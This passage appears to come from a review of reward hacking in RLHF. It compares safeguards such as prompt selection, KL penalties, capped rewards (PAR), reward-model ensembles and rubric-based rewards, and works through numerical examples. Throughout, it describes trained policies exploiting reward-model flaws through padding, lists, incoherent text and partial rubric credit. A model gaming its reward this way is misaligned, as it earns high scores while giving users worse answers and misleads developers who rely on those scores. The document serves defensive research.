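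Their rewards came from two sources. For some tasks, a program checked the answer, for example by running code. For the others, a language model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Reasoning tasks used a known solution as the reference. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary preference reward model picked the reference from several responses by the starting policy.

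About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, implying that the policy's answers were better than the references. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the references. Hacking was also more frequent and more severe at higher scores. Their selection method, Pre-PPO, therefore normalises scores within each type of task and adds the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts to the original million.

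Shen and colleagues also changed the order of training because some rewards stayed useful for longer than others. Test scores rose throughout training on tasks checked by a program, until about step 2,800 on tasks with a known solution as the reference, and only until about step 2,100 on open-ended tasks. They therefore trained the policy on coding prompts first, then added mathematics, and finally used the full mixture.

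| Training of the larger policy | Overall score, harder test set | Science and mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 34.0 | 28.0 | 48.5 |
| With selected prompts | 35.1 | 30.8 | 49.5 |
| With selected prompts, checkable tasks first | 35.4 | 31.9 | 50.7 |

Most of the overall gain came from selecting prompts, while the new order mainly helped with coding, science and mathematics. Human evaluators also preferred the combination, with the overall score rising from 64.4 to 67.6. With the smaller policy, prompt selection made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the ordinary run levelled off and the run with selected prompts kept improving, as one would expect if selection delays hacking.

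Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%, so the choice of prompts mattered. The researchers report no comparison with a random 10%, which would show how much selecting for low scores contributed. Putting the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back helped slightly. The benefit therefore seems to come from dropping open-ended prompts, where the reward model detected large differences between responses but not small ones. A policy that never trains on such prompts could still answer similar questions from users badly.

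### Limiting how far the policy moves

In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish between the information lost when a complex goal is reduced to a single score and the optimisation that exploits this loss. Curation addresses the lost information, and a KL penalty and early stopping limit the optimisation, whether the score is right or wrong. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so it acts much like early stopping. A larger dataset justifies a larger KL budget.

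The KL penalty can fail entirely when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that, if the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no gain in quality.

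Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them in 1% of its responses gains 15 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 responses gains the same 15 points at a divergence of 0.0003. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so their quality has hardly changed.

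Now suppose errors are light-tailed, with the chance of an error above t equal to e^(−t). Producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses adds 10 points and requires a divergence of about 10. Producing errors above a million in one of every 100,000 responses adds the same 10 points and requires about the same divergence, so making errors rarer and larger no longer reduces the divergence needed for a given gain.

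Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. Scores for ordinary language-model text roughly followed a bell curve. A search for high-scoring text found an extremely improbable sequence that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 and raise its average reward by about 0.02. Extreme errors therefore probably don't explain hacking in these two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

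The researchers suspect that errors that depend on quality cause the trouble. In an example adapted from theirs, quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right. For responses within one standard deviation of average quality, it adds random, light-tailed errors that average zero but have twice the spread of quality itself. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, so even the most extreme selection cannot raise average quality by more than one standard deviation. Cleaner comparisons between middling responses would help here, whereas a stronger penalty would only limit the selection.

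### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Another safeguard transforms the score before the policy trains on it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR):

reward = σ(r(response) − r(reference))

The reference is a response by the starting policy to the same prompt, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. The new reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993, and one that scores 10 points higher gets 0.99995. The last five points add only about 0.007 to the reward, so training does little to push the policy toward extreme scores.

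Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO and compared the final versions with the starting policy, using another language model as the judge.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate over the starting policy, corrected for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score from a reward model with averaged parameters | 60.7% | 4.73 |
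| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained on the unchanged score collapsed into long, often incoherent text. The KL penalty in these runs was very weak (0.005), which made a collapse more likely. In a separate test, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. In a second pass through the training data, PAR's win rate held steady while those of the two next-best methods declined.

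PAR helped less in other settings. With Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy still declined even with PAR, but ended with a win rate of about 62% instead of 52%. A Qwen policy did slightly better without PAR (84% against 81%). The researchers think PAR mainly steadies the part of PPO that predicts future rewards, which GRPO lacks. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can stretch small differences near the ceiling back to full size.

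The researchers acknowledge that PAR barely improves a policy's best checkpoint. But quality stays high for longer, so a developer can stop training when the reward levels off without having to find a brief peak. PAR also leaves the order of responses to a prompt unchanged, so it has no effect on best-of-n sampling and cannot correct a wrong ranking. Kwa and colleagues add that capping the reward can misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

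### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

The ensemble members were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Using the lowest member's score or penalising disagreement between members prevented overoptimisation in both cases. In PPO, these methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

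Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. If each score contains a shared error and an independent one, then for k members

variance of the average's error = shared variance + independent variance / k

With both variances equal to 1, the total is 2 for one model, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred, and it never drops below 1. In the earlier length example, a score lead of 0.405 for the longer response fits the labels best whatever the seed. Every member therefore learns roughly that lead, and it remains when their scores are averaged or the lowest is taken. The lead barely varies between members, so penalising variation does not help either. Coste and colleagues could not have detected this weakness in their experiment, because the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, and the noise added to the labels was random.

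Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining did best. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% for single models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with different pretraining. But even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some hacks. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length.

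The lists are especially hard to address through data curation because they were about as common in rejected responses as in preferred ones, so a developer who counted them would have found no imbalance to correct. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement among ensemble members is useful for responses similar to the training data, but that all the members can make the same mistake on responses far from it. Comparisons that include responses from the trained policy could supply the missing evidence about these unfamiliar responses.

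Ensembles can also be built with fewer computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. The ensemble members still learn from the same comparisons, so they inherit the same biases.

### Replacing preferences with rubrics

Some developers replace the preference score with a rubric. The reward is then usually the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that a response meets. This avoids the biases in preference labels, but the language model that checks the criteria can make mistakes, and the rubric may be incomplete.

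Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. Three stronger models then checked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated

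exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three stronger models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weaker checker, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the better checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both checkers mistakenly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required statement, or covered the right topic without making the right point.

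A better checker did not solve the second problem. The three stronger models compared the starting policy with the policy trained on medical questions using GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

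The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should include, and less than 9% to checking whether claims were true or whether the response avoided certain faults. A policy could therefore earn more reward by adding material, much as it can with a reward model that favours length. The evidence is correlational and each setting had only one training run, but the reversal between judging with and without the rubric is too large to dismiss.

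Weighted sums add another weakness, because a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. Suppose the correct diagnosis is worth 5 points and six minor details are worth 1 each. A wrong diagnosis with all six details scores 6 out of 11, and a correct one with none of them scores 5.

Several papers propose remedies for reward hacking in rubric-based training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, which is the closest equivalent to curating preference pairs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the judge to see when a policy starts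 to exploit them.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for early stopping that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. With the weaker checker, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of when the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

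### Experiments that vary both data and method

Few experiments test curation and another safeguard together. Coste and colleagues come closest to doing so for random label errors. They varied the number of comparisons with a quarter of the labels flipped, and found that ensembles added to the benefit of a larger dataset. Ensembles also helped more when labels were noisy, which suggests that cleaning labels and using an ensemble partly solve the same problem. Baldo and colleagues' penalties helped both before and after they retrained the reward model on exploits.

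For systematic biases, no experiment seems to have compared data with and without added ties or rewritten pairs, combining each in turn with an ensemble, PAR or a stronger KL penalty. Fu and colleagues point out that developers can combine PAR with better reward models, but they tested PAR against those methods rather than combining them. Shen and colleagues varied the prompts and their order while keeping the same reward system.

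### One reward model with three errors

Until someone runs that experiment, we can use simple arithmetic to illustrate how the safeguards might interact. For example, a reward model might have three errors, each of which makes it score a bad response higher than a good one.

- **A random label error.** An annotator clicked the wrong button on an unusual pair. One reward model scores the bad response 1.5 points too high relative to the good one, so that it leads by 1.5. Four others, trained with different seeds, give it leads of 0.2, −0.5, −0.8 and −0.9, for an average of −0.1 across all five.
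- **A shared length bias.** As in the earlier example, the longer response is slightly worse, but annotators' preference for length gives it a lead of 0.205 in every reward model.
- **A new exploit.** The starting policy writes a certain bad response once in a million times. No comparison resembles it, and every reward model gives it a lead of 5 points.

The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the bad response. In the first two cases, the starting policy gives the good and bad responses equally often. The KL penalty is β = 0.1 except in the second row, and PAR uses the good response as its reference. Curation means correcting the wrong label and adding four ties for each biased pair. We assume that correcting the label turns the lead of 1.5 into a deficit of 1.5.

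| Safeguard | Label error | Length bias | New exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the KL penalty | over 99.9% | 88.6% | over 99.9% |
| KL penalty four times as strong | 97.7% | 62.5% | 21.2% |
| PAR | 96.0% | 62.5% | 0.01% |
| Average of five reward models | 26.9% | 88.6% | over 99.9% |
| Curated comparisons | under 0.1% | 23.0% | over 99.9% |
| Curated comparisons and PAR | 4.0% | 42.5% | 0.01% |

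The ensemble catches the label error because its members disagree about the unusual pair. If the training data had many similar pairs, even a single reward model would probably rank the responses correctly. Only curation reverses the length bias. PAR and the stronger penalty reduce it by the same amount, since for small leads PAR acts like a penalty four times as strong. PAR does far better than the stronger penalty on the new exploit, because its ceiling cuts a large lead much more than a small one.

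Of the options in the table, only combining curation with PAR keeps the bad response in the minority in all three cases, but PAR also weakens the corrected preference for the shorter response. Lowering β to 0.025 would bring the longer response back down to about 23%, but the exploit would then make up at least 99.7% of the policy's output for its prompt.

PAR also makes the exploit harder to find. A reviewer would have to read thousands of answers to that prompt to see an exploit that appears in 0.01% of them. A developer could first train a separate test policy with a weak penalty and no ceiling, so that the exploit would dominate its output. The developer could then add comparisons against the exploit before training the policy meant for users.
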